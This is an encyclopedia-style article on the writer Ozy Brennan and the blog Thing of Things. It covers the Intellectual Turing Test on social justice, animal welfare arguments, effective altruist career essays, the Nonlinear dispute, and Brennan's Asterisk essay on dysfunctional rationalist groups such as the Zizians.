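# Ozy Brennan and the blog Thing of Things

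## Early blogging and the WordPress years

Ozy Brennan is a writer and animal welfare researcher, best known for the blog Thing of Things, which ran on WordPress until Brennan moved it to Substack in 2021. Brennan writes as a member of two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism, and often about what goes wrong in them, as in a later magazine essay on rationalist groups that harmed their members. In *EA Blog Recommendation*, Gaensbauer (2022) recommended the blog to other effective altruists and attributed its appeal to the range of Brennan's experience, which included living in conservative parts of the United States and in the San Francisco Bay Area, taking part in both the social justice movement and the rationalist one, and spending six years researching wild animal welfare.

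### The movements around the blog

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a group blog and forum that the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its founding texts are the Sequences, several hundred essays in which Yudkowsky explained how to think more clearly. The essays compare beliefs to maps, which should predict what a person will see and be redrawn when they get it wrong. Much of the series describes how people avoid changing their beliefs, such as by looking for evidence on only one side, or by holding a belief because it marks them as a member of a group. Yudkowsky wrote the essays partly because he thought advanced AI might destroy humanity and wanted more people who could reason about the danger.

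Readers of the Sequences picked up habits of argument along with the ideas. They put numbers on their confidence, bet on disagreements, and asked one another what evidence would change their minds. Much of this reached a wider public through Slate Star Codex, the blog of a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. According to the EA Forum, Alexander had earlier contributed to LessWrong as "Yvain" and later replaced Slate Star Codex with Astral Codex Ten.

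Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. A donor might compare mosquito nets for children in malarial regions with a campaign against cages for hens, or with research meant to lower the risk of human extinction, and try to estimate the lives saved or suffering prevented per dollar. Many effective altruists are also rationalists, and both movements like to quantify things, but rationalists are mainly concerned with how to think rather than what to do with their money and careers.

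On blogs of the 2010s, "social justice" commonly meant a loose body of feminist, anti-racist and LGBT activism, along with its vocabulary and its norms about acceptable speech. Opponents often called its adherents "social justice warriors", or SJWs. Brennan had readers in both camps, and two of Brennan's projects from 2016 deal with how people can find out whether they have understood someone they disagree with.

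### Against steelmanning

The rationalists' usual answer to that problem was steelmanning, which means answering the strongest argument for an opponent's conclusion, even if the opponent never made it. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man, a weaker argument than the one the opponent made. LessWrong users often recommended steelmanning as a courtesy and as a way to avoid easy victories over weak arguments.

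By August 2016 Brennan had published a post titled "Against Steelmanning", and Yudkowsky commented on it on Facebook that month. *Self-Reflection and Self-Loathing*, on the blog The Merely Real, describes Brennan's practical objection that when Alice sets out to improve Bob's argument, she may not understand it as well as she thinks. For example, Bob might oppose a new block of flats because he values the neighborhood as it is. Alice, who thinks about housing in terms of prices, might rebuild his view as a claim that the flats will raise rents, and then refute that claim. Her version may be better economics, and she may feel that she has been generous, but she hasn't addressed his reason for opposing the flats. She also has no way of noticing this, because she judged the improved argument herself after writing it.

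Steelmanning can be defended as a way to study a question. Somebody who wants to know whether the flats should be built needs the best case against them, whoever holds it, and Bob's own reasons matter only for understanding Bob. This defence seems right, but it doesn't answer Brennan's objection to using steelmanning to understand or persuade a particular person.

### The Intellectual Turing Test

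Alice has no judge other than herself. The economist Bryan Caplan had proposed a way to provide one, the Ideological Turing Test. As LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* page describes it, Caplan, a libertarian, enters a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers question the room for an hour, then vote on who the impostor is. The liberal economist Paul Krugman then takes the same test among five libertarians. The name refers to Alan Turing's test for machines, which a program passes if a human questioner cannot tell it from a person.

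Rationalists had taken up the idea before Brennan did. LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* heading includes a 2013 essay by the user palladias, "Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument", and the results of a test on vegetarianism that the user Raelifin posted in October 2015. Brennan's test was about social justice. Posting as ozymandias (2016), in *Intellectual Turing Test*, they explained that the blog had a good balance of readers for and against it, and that someone who could convince opponents that they were on the same side understood the opposing position "on a deep level". Entries were open for a week, and Brennan suspended one of the blog's standing rules to accept submissions from neoreactionaries, adherents of an online movement hostile to democracy and to equality as an ideal.

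Entrants answered a set of questions as themselves and again in the character of someone on the other side. Readers then judged which entries were sincere. One participant, a blogger who supports social justice, took second place among those posing as its opponents and described the contest afterwards. The questions, as Ampersand, in *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, reproduced them, were these:

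- What norms of discussion do you follow, and should everyone else follow them too?
- What is the real reason you believe what you believe, and what would convince you that you are wrong?
- Explain Gamergate.

Gamergate was an online campaign that began in 2014. Supporters called it a protest against corrupt games journalism and political pressure on game makers, while critics called it a harassment campaign against women in the industry. It made a good test item because the two sides disagreed about what had happened as well as who was right, so an impostor had to know the other side's version of events.

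Brennan's format was less demanding than Caplan's, in which a questioner in a chat room could press an entrant on a weak answer. Brennan's entrants had a week to answer three set questions and could keep to what they had prepared. desipis, one of Ampersand's readers, suggested having each entrant's two characters debate each other while readers guessed which was real, which would have restored some of that pressure.

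### How one entrant did it

Ampersand imagined a character modeled on Cathy Young, a Russian-born journalist and critic of contemporary feminism, and tried to work out how someone like Young would answer, without copying her. The character came to America as a child from a communist country and has valued liberty ever since. This person is polite to opponents because a skeptic may find a hole in one's logic, and objects to social justice activism mainly because it makes people afraid of being attacked for speaking. In answer to the question about changing one's mind, the character calls the belief in liberty close to unshakeable but names a smaller belief that could be tested. The character would change position if better research showed that sexist employers, rather than women's job preferences, cause most of the wage gap between men and women.

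The character says of Gamergate that activists had taken over much of culture through social pressure and unfair accusations of bigotry. In this account, reviewers cared more about politics than about whether a game was good, juries gave prizes to dull games with the right message, and designers feared the mob. Eventually people pushed back.

The answers convinced 75% of readers, although Ampersand was unhappy with them and had sent Brennan a revision. Brennan posted the original. The changes in the revision are small, and all soften the original. It cuts "unfair" from a complaint about "unfair reviews" and adds a footnote acknowledging that many social justice activists mean well. Ampersand evidently thought that a real opponent of this type would concede more.

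When a reader asked for rebuttals, Ampersand rebutted the Gamergate answer line by line. Ampersand argued that it treats every complaint of sexism in games as an unfair accusation, when some of the complaints are fair and some were mild and polite. In Ampersand's view, it also wrongly presents criticism of a game as an attempt to silence someone, and a difference in taste as proof that a jury was corrupt. The line about designers afraid of a mob alludes to a change in the game Overwatch that, according to Ampersand, involved no mob: someone politely criticized a character's victory pose on a forum the makers ran for such comments, and the makers agreed and changed it.

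The writer who had persuaded three in four readers thought the argument was bad and could say exactly where. A high score is evidence that an entrant knows how the other side reasons, but the entrant may still have contempt for that reasoning. Another commenter, Elusis, recalled quarrels of this kind in which one side complains that its opponents never try to see things from its perspective, and the opponents answer that they understand it perfectly well and still think it is wrong. The test can show that such opponents sometimes do understand the view they reject.

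### Which side understood the other better?

Ampersand also worked out how the two camps had done as groups.

| | Supporters of social justice posing as opponents | Opponents posing as supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 9 | 8 |
| Writers who convinced at least half of readers | 8 | 3 |
| Average share of readers convinced | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| Average without the highest and lowest scores | 65% | 45.5% |
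| Best score | 85% (Daniel) | 95% (Toggle) |

Individual skill clearly varied a lot on both sides. The best imitation came from the weaker group, and the averages imply that one supporter of social justice convinced only about one reader in seven. Still, the gap between the groups is large. If they were equally good at this, a split as lopsided as eight out of nine against three out of eight would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Ampersand called the sample "admittedly tiny" and concluded only that, within it, supporters of social justice were better at faking.

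The percentage of readers convinced is also hard to interpret alone, because readers doubted sincere entries too. Ampersand's sincere entry supporting social justice tied for the most doubted of the genuine ones, and Ampersand thought this might be because it was short and hurried. A perfect imitation would convince readers as often as a sincere entry does, which need not be 50% of the time. If readers believed sincere opponents of social justice about 62% of the time, the average imitation of them was as convincing as the real thing, but if readers believed them 90% of the time, they were catching a fair number of the fakes.

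Commenters on both blogs raised a different objection, that one side is easier to imitate than the other. On Thing of Things, a commenter called Aapje compared the contest to one between communists and anti-communists. Communists share a doctrine and know it well, so a small mistake gives an impostor away. Anti-communists may be social democrats, anarchists or monarchists, and a social democrat will not notice a sloppy imitation of a monarchist. Similarly, people oppose social justice for many unrelated reasons, and almost any of them will sound plausible to somebody. Ben Lehman, a commenter on Ampersand's blog, was unimpressed by this kind of argument because he thought everyone believes that their enemies are unified and their friends are a squabbling crowd. He has a point about this bias, but "anti-social-justice" describes people only by what they reject, so the group would be somewhat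 more varied even if nobody were biased. Adding entrants who know little about either camp could settle the dispute. If they also found it easier to pass as opponents of social justice, the difference would come from the role itself.

Aapje also doubted that the supporters who entered were typical. A social justice activist who reads rationalist blogs is probably already impatient with parts of the movement, and can write down those criticisms honestly, change some of the jargon, and pass. Several entrants said they had done this. Ampersand had not, though author and character clearly overlap, since the rebuttal concedes that people inspired by social justice sometimes behave repugnantly. Aapje wanted the experiment repeated with fiercer partisans, and expected them to do much worse.

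David Simon, another commenter, noticed the influence of the rationalist community in many of the entries. The questions also used the community's idiom, asking people about their discussion norms and what evidence would overturn their ideology. An activist unfamiliar with that idiom might have given a sincere answer that sounded fake to Brennan's readers. The contest therefore measured how well two camps within one readership understood each other, and its results are weak evidence about the much larger public dispute. Simon wanted a rerun with a broader group of writers and judges. Ampersand did too, but could not think of any community besides Brennan's blog where both sides were present in numbers and willing to treat each other with respect.

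## The Substack newsletter, effective altruism and animal welfare

Since 2021, Brennan has published Thing of Things on Substack, which emails each post to subscribers. Many posts are free, others are for paying subscribers, and some paid posts have a free opening. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed 473 issues and "hundreds" of paid subscribers. It also described the newsletter as daily, but 473 issues in five years is a little under two a week.

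The subjects vary a lot. In the weeks before that listing, Brennan interviewed the fiction writer Alicorn about why stories don't need conflict, asked American readers to call their senators about a farming bill, explained how language models play characters, and complained in a post for paying readers about the usual names for the stages of childhood. The previous autumn, Brennan (2025) wrote in *Thing of Things* about thought experiments, J. K. Rowling and the idea that gender is a performance, and published an anonymous guest's account of selling sex in the Bay Area. Brennan was also selling a novella and offering life coaching and consulting.

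### Animal suffering

Alongside the blog, Brennan worked as a researcher at Wild-Animal Suffering Research and later at the Shrimp Welfare Project. In July 2022, Gaensbauer mentioned Brennan's six years of wild animal research, which would have started in 2016 or earlier. Researchers in this field ask how much wild animals suffer from hunger, disease, parasites and predators, and whether people could reduce that suffering without causing something worse. According to Asterisk's *Contributors*, the Shrimp Welfare Project works to improve the lives of farmed shrimp. Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, a former investment banker, is one of its founders.

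In the short post "What Is It Like For Animals To Suffer", subtitled "Like us, probably", Brennan argues against people who think that simple minds suffer less. They often point out that a chicken may have no idea of the future, cannot reflect on its own feelings or reason abstractly, and has simpler pleasures than a person. Brennan replies that a person in the worst pain can't plan, reflect or reason abstractly either, gets nothing from poetry or old friendships, and just hurts. If losing these abilities doesn't make the person's agony matter less, a chicken's agony shouldn't matter less because it lacks them. Brennan concludes that for chickens that grow so fast that their legs are broken all their lives, the experience is the same as it would be for a human.

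The first half of this argument is strong, because agony does not seem to need abstract thought. But a chicken could lack abstract thought and also feel less pain than a person does. The comparison with a human in agony can't rule that out, because the human brain may produce more intense pain even when it has stopped reasoning. *Might intense agony be widespread*, an EA Forum essay, cites a 2024 report by Fischer and colleagues, who used behavioral evidence to estimate that shrimp suffer 8% as intensely as humans on average, and carp 24%. These numbers are very uncertain. If the shrimp estimate is right, the experience is not the same, but twelve or thirteen shrimp would together suffer as much as one person. The essay uses the estimates as a reason to take simple creatures seriously.

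Brennan's argument also covers only extreme pain. A dying soldier suffers partly from knowing that they will never see home again, and a chicken presumably has no equivalent. But a patient at the dentist can take comfort in knowing that the pain will stop. A complex mind can therefore make ordinary suffering worse or better, and Brennan leaves open which happens more often.

The farming bill was the Save Our Bacon Act, part of the Farm Bill before the US Senate in 2026. Brennan explained in the appeal that Reletter lists that many states set welfare rules for all animal products sold there, wherever the animals lived. California, for example, bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in crates too small to turn around in. The Act would stop states from applying such rules to meat from elsewhere. A state could still regulate its own farms, but this would do little for most of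 the pigs its residents eat, and it would give farmers in other states an advantage. Supporters of the Act object that Californians are in effect writing rules for farmers in Iowa, who can't vote in California. That is a fair complaint about who gets to decide, although Iowan farmers can still sell to the rest of the country.

### Is the movement its own best product?

Few moral thinkers of earlier centuries treated farmed animals as a priority. Effective altruists may be overlooking an equally large problem, which they call Cause X. In *The Best Product Of The EA Movement Is The EA Movement*, Brennan argues that we should expect such a problem because nearly all the intelligent, wise and ethical people who were deeply committed to doing good in the past were wrong about what mattered most. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to get it right. If it hasn't, Brennan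 argues, as in the title, that a community able to notice its mistake and move its money and people to the better cause may be worth more than anything it currently funds.

The same history can count against the conclusion. The people who missed the great wrongs of their time were also intelligent and sincere, so effective altruists need some reason to think they will do better at finding Cause X. Brennan's subtitle mentions empiricism, and a habit of checking beliefs against evidence would help with factual mistakes, such as backing a medical program that doesn't work. It would help less with moral mistakes, since many defenders of slavery knew how slaves lived.

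The subtitle also mentions the "hinge of history", the idea that people alive now have unusual influence over the long-run future. If they do, the chance to act on present causes may pass while they look for a better one. There is also a practical risk that members who see the movement itself as its best product will justify spending a lot of money on recruitment, conferences and socializing, and it is hard for them to tell from the inside whether that money is doing any good.

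### Monks and everyone else

Two of Brennan's posts discuss who belongs to the effective altruism community and how much it asks of them. In *EA Dedicates*, posted in June 2022, again as ozymandias (2022), Brennan proposed the name "dedicates" for people who organize their whole lives around doing good. Dedicates have friends and hobbies, but justify them as ways to stay fit for work. Other effective altruists also care about their children, their art or a personal cause. Brennan thought the two groups made each other miserable. Talk of work-life balance can leave dedicates feeling that nobody respects what they give up, while the existence of dedicates can make everyone else feel like failures.

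Brennan compares dedicates to monks, whom a religion needs and admires without expecting most believers to join them. A dedicate will usually get more done than a similar person with divided loyalties. But people who care about several things also do an enormous amount of good, and they make the movement more resilient. If effective altruism turns out to be a mistake, somebody who has children or art to fall back on can more easily admit it, and is more likely to have friends outside the movement who will say so. Brennan suggests trying the dedicated life for about six months and expects many people to move in and out of it.

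Julia Wise, whom Brennan names as one of the best effective altruists who are not dedicates, had objected to this kind of sorting six years earlier. The labels then were "hardcore" and "softcore", which a post by Brennan had helped to spread. In *Against segregating EAs*, Wise (2016) argued that "softcore" would always sound a bit insulting, whatever the intention, and doubted that other movements divided their members this way. "Dedicate" is a better word, but it makes everyone else a "non-dedicate", and a person who needs evenings off may still wonder whether to leave a job to someone who would work eighty hours a week.

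Brennan's advice to dedicates about company has a more serious problem. They should avoid partners who will try to talk them into working less, and their friends "need to be completely on board" with their life's work. This may prevent many quarrels, but it also removes the outside check that Brennan values in everyone else. Brennan's example of a highly effective dedicate was Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the world's youngest billionaires. Five months later his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. His case suggests that the people who can do the most good by working without distraction can also do the most harm, and that they need skeptical friends more than others do, though one case doesn't prove that total devotion leads to fraud.

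*Career Advice for the Everyday Effective Altruist* is for readers who will never be in that position. Brennan thinks 80,000 Hours, the best-known source of career advice for effective altruists, writes mainly for graduates of elite universities. Brennan advises everyone else to check first whether they could work on an important problem, since charities also need accountants and personal assistants. Someone from a country without a strong animal advocacy movement could help found one, because outsiders tend to misread the local culture. People who can't do such work can avoid harmful trades such as factory farming, earn more and donate some of it, and help other effective altruists with tasks such as childcare or editing.

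Brennan gives the example of a home health aide earning $26,000 a year who retrains as a nurse earning $77,000. If she gives away a tenth of her income, she can donate $5,100 more each year, which Brennan estimates will save an extra one and a half lives. This implies a cost of about $3,400 per life. Brennan also claims that a median American household giving a tenth of its income could save nearly two lives a year. A commenter questioned this, saying that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for $2,300, which would raise the total to three. They differ only over the cost of saving a life, and neither calculation counts the cost of retraining, which for a nurse includes tuition and perhaps years of lower pay.

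Brennan also wants effective altruists to spread out across professions, and suggests that they consider not becoming programmers. Nobody in 1990 would have guessed how much food scientists would matter to animal advocacy, which now needs meat substitutes that taste good. Wise was a social worker before she supported local effective altruist groups, and the movement needed one person with that training. But for somebody who could be a programmer, this advice conflicts with the advice to earn more, and that is the weak point in Brennan's argument. The lost donations are fairly certain, while the chance of turning out to be the one social worker the movement needs is small. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the other professions to somebody else, even though the group benefits from diversity.

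### The dispute over Nonlinear

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. It ran small projects for effective altruists, including a podcast of forum posts read aloud, writing prizes, and a program to help people start charities. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked for the organization that runs LessWrong, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* after investigating for 100 to 200 hours. Pace alleged that two former workers, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had depended on their bosses for money, companionship and legal status, had ended up worse off, and had good reason to fear retaliation.

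Woods answered in December with more than 70,000 words. In *Nonlinear's Evidence*, she wrote that Pace had relied mostly on two of 21 employees, who wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted, and that one of the two had accused most of her previous employers of abuse. She also denied particular charges, including that Nonlinear had refused to get food for Alice when she was ill. Woods wrote that her colleagues had spent days finding food for Alice while ill or injured themselves.

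Brennan read all of it for *Practically A Book Review* and found fault with both sides. Pace had made several factual errors, such as writing that Chloe risked jail for driving without a license when the penalty was a $50 fine. Brennan thought these errors were typical of a first-time investigative journalist. They judged Woods more harshly, because she put her own paraphrases in quotation marks and once answered a statement by Pace as though Chloe had made it. They also condemned her for disclosing private medical information about Alice. Brennan worked out from the messages that Alice had eaten mashed potatoes and a light breakfast between one dinner and the dinner two days later, although there seems to have been other vegan food in the house. Brennan thought that Alice had exaggerated, as angry people often do, and that Pace's wording, that she "barely ate for two days", was correct.

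Brennan then based most of the case on facts both sides accepted. Alice and Chloe traveled and lived with their employers, who were also their friends and mentors. Each received $1,000 a month plus room, board and expenses, a package Woods valued at $70,000 to $75,000 a year. Brennan objected that a worker can save cash, give it away or spend it on a doctor, but can't do any of that with a ziplining trip. About a quarter of what Nonlinear spent on Chloe went on things she needed for the job, such as flights and a laptop, which most employers would not count as pay. Woods also acknowledged asking Alice, who was in Mexico, to bring back stimulant medication that pharmacies in some parts of the country sell without a prescription. Brennan pointed out that carrying it over the border without a prescription is a felony, and thought Woods probably hadn't known this.

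Brennan concluded that Woods and Spartz were badly suited to mentoring young people, and advised against letting the pair promote themselves at effective altruist conferences or on the 80,000 Hours job board until they accepted some ordinary norms, such as paying people in money. Brennan did not think they were "evil, abusive, or culty", and did not want the movement to expel them completely.

Commenters disputed parts of this. One pointed out that Nonlinear had eventually switched to cash when asked. Another thought Brennan's view defensible overall but too hard on the tone of the reply. This commenter argued that Pace's process had left Woods writing for readers already primed to distrust her, and that few people write well under that pressure. A reader who had taken coaching calls with Woods found them very helpful and noted that nobody had listed Nonlinear's achievements. These are reasonable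 points about fairness, but they don't affect Brennan's objection to one person being boss, landlord, friend and mentor at once, which rests on arrangements Woods herself described.

In 2024 Brennan followed the review with *Against Nonlinear*, which is more about effective altruism than about the two workers. A LessWrong user's summary lists four complaints: Nonlinear made doing good look glamorous, ranked people by their access to exclusive gatherings, neglected paperwork, and exploited the trust that effective altruists place in one another. Brennan wrote that the word "yachting" should not appear in the description of an effective altruist job. Another reader thought the complaint about exclusive gatherings was that Nonlinear cared about status when it should have been making its interns better at their jobs.

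A commenter who considered these complaints milder than the original accusations suspected Brennan of retreating to claims that were easier to defend. Others replied that the earlier review had dealt with the accusations. The paperwork complaint led to a longer argument. One commenter held that most effective organizations cut corners, and that it can be sensible to skip a form nobody checks if doing it properly would take a lawyer costing $180,000 a year. Another commenter, Viliam, answered that once people admire cutting corners as a sign of genius, they will welcome sloppy organizations for their sloppiness, and predicted that the groups that cut the most corners would do the least good. Nobody produced data, and the two positions are compatible, since skipping a form can be sensible even if boasting about it is a bad sign.

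The most thorough objection came from a commenter called Trace, whose comment CinnasVerses (2026) later reposted. Trace thought that a movement run on Brennan's preferences would "either fail as a subculture or deserve to fail", because its members would constantly be searching one another for flaws that justified exclusion. The objection has some merit, since a joke about yachting can easily become a test of who belongs. But Brennan's practical recommendations concerned an employer's conduct and its access to job boards and conferences, and a movement can forgive its members while still being careful about where it sends inexperienced people to work.

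### How other writers regard the blog

In the 2022 recommendation, Gaensbauer valued Brennan mainly for the ability to explain effective altruism to a broad readership and other worldviews to effective altruists. Gaensbauer also noted that Brennan followed development economics and work on the long-term future as well as animal welfare. In the comments, Devin Kalish seconded the recommendation and singled out the post on animal suffering.

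Scott Alexander has sent readers to the blog for years. An index page titled *Ozy* lists eight Astral Codex Ten posts that mention it between December 2022 and December 2025, most of them collections of links. Alexander also inspired the newsletter's motto. Nietzsche distinguished "master morality", which admires strength and achievement, from "slave morality", which admires humility. Alexander described an essay by Brennan against making oneself small as a manifesto for master morality, and Brennan adopted the title "the nicest herrenmoralist", from the German for "master moralist".

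Brennan accepted the label more readily than the theory. In *Weird Nerd Moralism*, Brennan (2024) made fun of people who credit master morality with great buildings such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Brennan argued that these people admire Homeric heroes such as Achilles, who never invested in public works, that barbarian warlords destroyed far more fine buildings than they put up, and that Christians, the supposed slave moralists, built the Gothic cathedrals.

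Alexander does not always side with Brennan. When the writer Charles Lehman proposed a plan for dealing with mentally ill homeless people, Brennan replied that it would unnecessarily commit many harmless people who were managing well. Alexander linked to the reply and predicted that Lehman would deny this.

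## The essays in Asterisk Magazine

Asterisk is a quarterly nonprofit magazine that runs on donations, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large effective altruist funder. Brennan has written two pieces for it, a book review in March 2023 and an essay in August 2025 about rationalist groups that went badly wrong.

### Nussbaum and wonder

Brennan's *The Virtue of Wonder* reviews *Justice for Animals* by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum extends to animals the capabilities approach, a theory of justice that she and the economist Amartya Sen developed for humans. It holds that a society owes each person a real opportunity to do what a flourishing life requires, such as eating well, reading, voting and planning their own future, whether or not they take it. Nussbaum thinks animals have similar claims that vary by species, since dolphins, for example, need a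 social group and polar bears don't. On this view, factory farming is an injustice as well as a harm, and letting a wild animal die of a treatable illness is in principle as unjust as letting a child die of one.

Brennan warned that even animal advocates would find this hard to accept. It would require huge interventions in nature, and Nussbaum gives no clear way to weigh a predator's needs against its prey's. Brennan suggested that Nussbaum might answer that, as a political philosopher, she is offering a starting point for deliberation rather than a finished policy.

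Brennan most liked Nussbaum's emphasis on wonder, which combines amazement at how an animal lives with curiosity about why it behaves as it does. Animal advocates already value compassion and outrage, but wonder is rarer among them. Nussbaum uses it to argue against what she calls the "So Like Us" approach. Some advocates defend gorillas because they can learn sign language, which gorillas don't use with one another. Nussbaum would rather people valued them for their nests, their tools and their own kind of empathy. Brennan's post on animal suffering also argues from likeness, but it is compatible with Nussbaum's position because it compares pain, while she objects to tests of human-like intelligence.

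Nussbaum bases moral concern on "significant striving", the ability to pursue goals that matter and set aside those that don't, while utilitarians base it on the ability to suffer. She thinks this makes little difference in practice, because animals evolved pain and pleasure in order to choose between goals. Brennan, then a researcher at the Shrimp Welfare Project, objected mainly that a shrimp might suffer without having any significant aim, and asked whether Nussbaum would be indifferent to its pain. Nussbaum could bet that no such animal exists, or agree that its pain matters anyway, which would concede the point to the utilitarians.

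Brennan also thought Nussbaum exaggerated her distance from utilitarians. Nussbaum supposed that utilitarians would accept an elephant living without company as long as it had food and medical care. Brennan pointed out that loneliness hurts, and that most utilitarians use a standard such as the Five Freedoms, a list of welfare conditions that includes the freedom to behave normally. This answer holds for elephants as they are, but if breeders produced one that didn't mind being alone, a utilitarian would have little reason to object, while Nussbaum could still say that it had lost something.

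Brennan argued that wonder is a more reliable motive for helping animals than compassion, because the amount of animal suffering can make people despair, while wonder gives them something to aim for. The examples are dolphins that find buried mines and octopuses that squirt water at lightbulbs to burn them out. It is harder to feel wonder at one shrimp among thousands in a pond, so advocates for farmed shrimp may have to rely on compassion.

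### An insider's investigation

For the second essay, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to various groups on the edge of the rationalist community, as well as people who remembered its early years. Brennan disclosed that they are a rationalist and had close personal and professional ties to some of the interviewees. Brennan argued that, because of this, people who are often hostile to outsiders were unusually honest in the interviews. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, however, so nobody else can check how representative they are.

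Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. The Browser's *Rationalist Life*, a list of recommended articles, presented the essay as an insider's analysis. In *Why are there so many rationalist cults?*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a user called meowface thought the essay was basically the only fair look at the subject. Another user, throwanem, saw it as an attempt to separate good rationalists from cultists, and thought the author and the magazine were too close to the community to be convincing. Brennan calls the community "remarkably functional" without offering any measurement. But they also put some of the blame on the community's founding texts and on habits most members are proud of, which suggests the essay isn't a whitewash.

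Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless, and calls the harmful ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what a cult is. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader was Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, and its metaphysical system was based on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Leverage Research was an organization in Oakland, California, whose staff spent much of their time studying and trying to improve their own minds.

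The Zizians are vegan anarchists and transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. Their alleged leader is a blogger called Ziz LaSota. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) outlined the six deaths connected with them. In a dispute over rent, one of the group stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot two of them, killing one. Lind survived but was stabbed to death in January 2025, allegedly by Maximilian Snyder, a programmer, to stop Lind from testifying. A Border Patrol agent and another Zizian died in a gunfight in Vermont, and the parents of a different member died of gunshot wounds at home in Pennsylvania. In November 2026, LaSota was set to represent herself in a federal case in Maryland that concerns guns rather than any of the deaths (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

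### How a group goes wrong

Brennan's explanation starts with the Sequences. Readers could easily come away thinking that Yudkowsky had worked out an art of thinking that would solve their problems and put them among the few people shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this isn't true, and adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult. But some readers arrive wanting an authority to perfect their minds and give them a part in saving the world. They find ordinary people whose methods they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

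The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position because they were, for example, mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially common among them, which Brennan attributes to families cutting them off and the difficulty of finding friends who accept them. People in precarious positions are easier to mistreat and less able to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people in the same group could have very different experiences, depending partly on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

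But vulnerable recruits also joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and did well there. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, so he did both. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan concludes that Blume's housemates turned his idealism into skills that he could use anywhere. One interviewee thought that the early rationalists stopped helping people like Blume once they became successful. Brennan wasn't sure, since the community still helps many such people and fails many others.

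A group's daily activities seem to matter a great deal. People from Benton House remembered learning to drive, helping somebody immigrate, and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People in or near the dysfunctional groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled an intention to let down one's comrades. Brennan argues that hours of this can make any conflict seem both very important and impossible to solve. A group that studies only itself can believe almost anything, because it has no outside goal to show whether it has succeeded.

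Benton House is a single case, and Brennan chose it knowing that it had turned out well. A better comparison comes from inside Leverage, where groups with practical projects, such as starting a cryptocurrency called Reserve, were more functional than those that worked on psychology. The groups shared a founder and much of their culture, so neither can explain the difference. The difference might come from who joined each group, if steadier people preferred to work on a cryptocurrency. Brennan also discusses the Center for Applied Rationality, which might seem like an exception because it teaches reasoning techniques. It mostly tries new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and drops the techniques that don't seem to help.

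Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, acting on everything a belief implies, and who have "agency", the willingness to pursue a goal by unusual means. Brennan thinks the combination is dangerous when the belief is wrong. Leverage's staff tried to understand themselves with a theory that was too simple. Someone using Leverage's technique for finding their "real" beliefs might conclude from a passing irritation that they didn't love their partner, and end the relationship. Dill taught that people act from hidden selfish motives. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again.

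Brennan defends these habits by pointing out that rationalists were right early about COVID-19 and the danger of AI. Hacker News user pavlov objected that the World Health Organization also warned about COVID and that anyone who had seen *The Terminator* could worry about AI. Another user, skybrian, replied that the organization did not declare a pandemic until 11 March 2020, and that some rationalists, among others, had been earlier. The rationalists were early, but two successes picked in hindsight can't show how often people are right to trust their own reasoning over everyone else's.

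Several interviewees thought consequentialism was an especially risky idea to take seriously. Dill had persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If only results matter, almost any amount of their time and money was worth spending on his recovery. They could have refused on consequentialist grounds, because nobody had good evidence that he was a genius or that their devotion would cure him. But a person who thinks nobody may demand certain sacrifices can refuse without first winning that argument.

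AI raises the stakes further, because many rationalists expect a machine with general human abilities soon and expect it to wipe out humanity unless somebody makes a heroic effort to prevent this. Most people can't do technical safety research or write AI policy. Brennan describes them drifting between small grants and badly run nonprofits, or joining a dysfunctional group because it offers them some way to help. Those who think their own procrastination or trauma is keeping them from preventing extinction will also sit through many painful conversations in the hope of fixing it. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians added that when everything is momentous, a gunfight with the police can seem no more unusual than an argument about who washed the dishes.

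Isolation makes all of this worse, and nobody has to plan it. Leverage gave many of its researchers work, housing, meals, friends, romance and a kind of therapy, until they had little reason to see anyone else. They had to defend their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them. The research groups also kept secrets from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't check the others. Dill isolated people more deliberately. If a follower objected to his behavior, he consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

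### Brennan's recommendations

Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to do things they can visibly fail at. Brennan considers long, tense conversations about a group's own feelings a warning sign, and says people with nowhere else to go should be cautious about joining any group that demands a lot of them.

They should also trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting somebody is acceptable. Hacker News users made the same point with arithmetic. One, jl6, wrote that each step in such an argument is "a little bit leaky". If ten steps are each 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Brennan also asks the community to consider "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold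 even when someone has a really good argument for breaking them.

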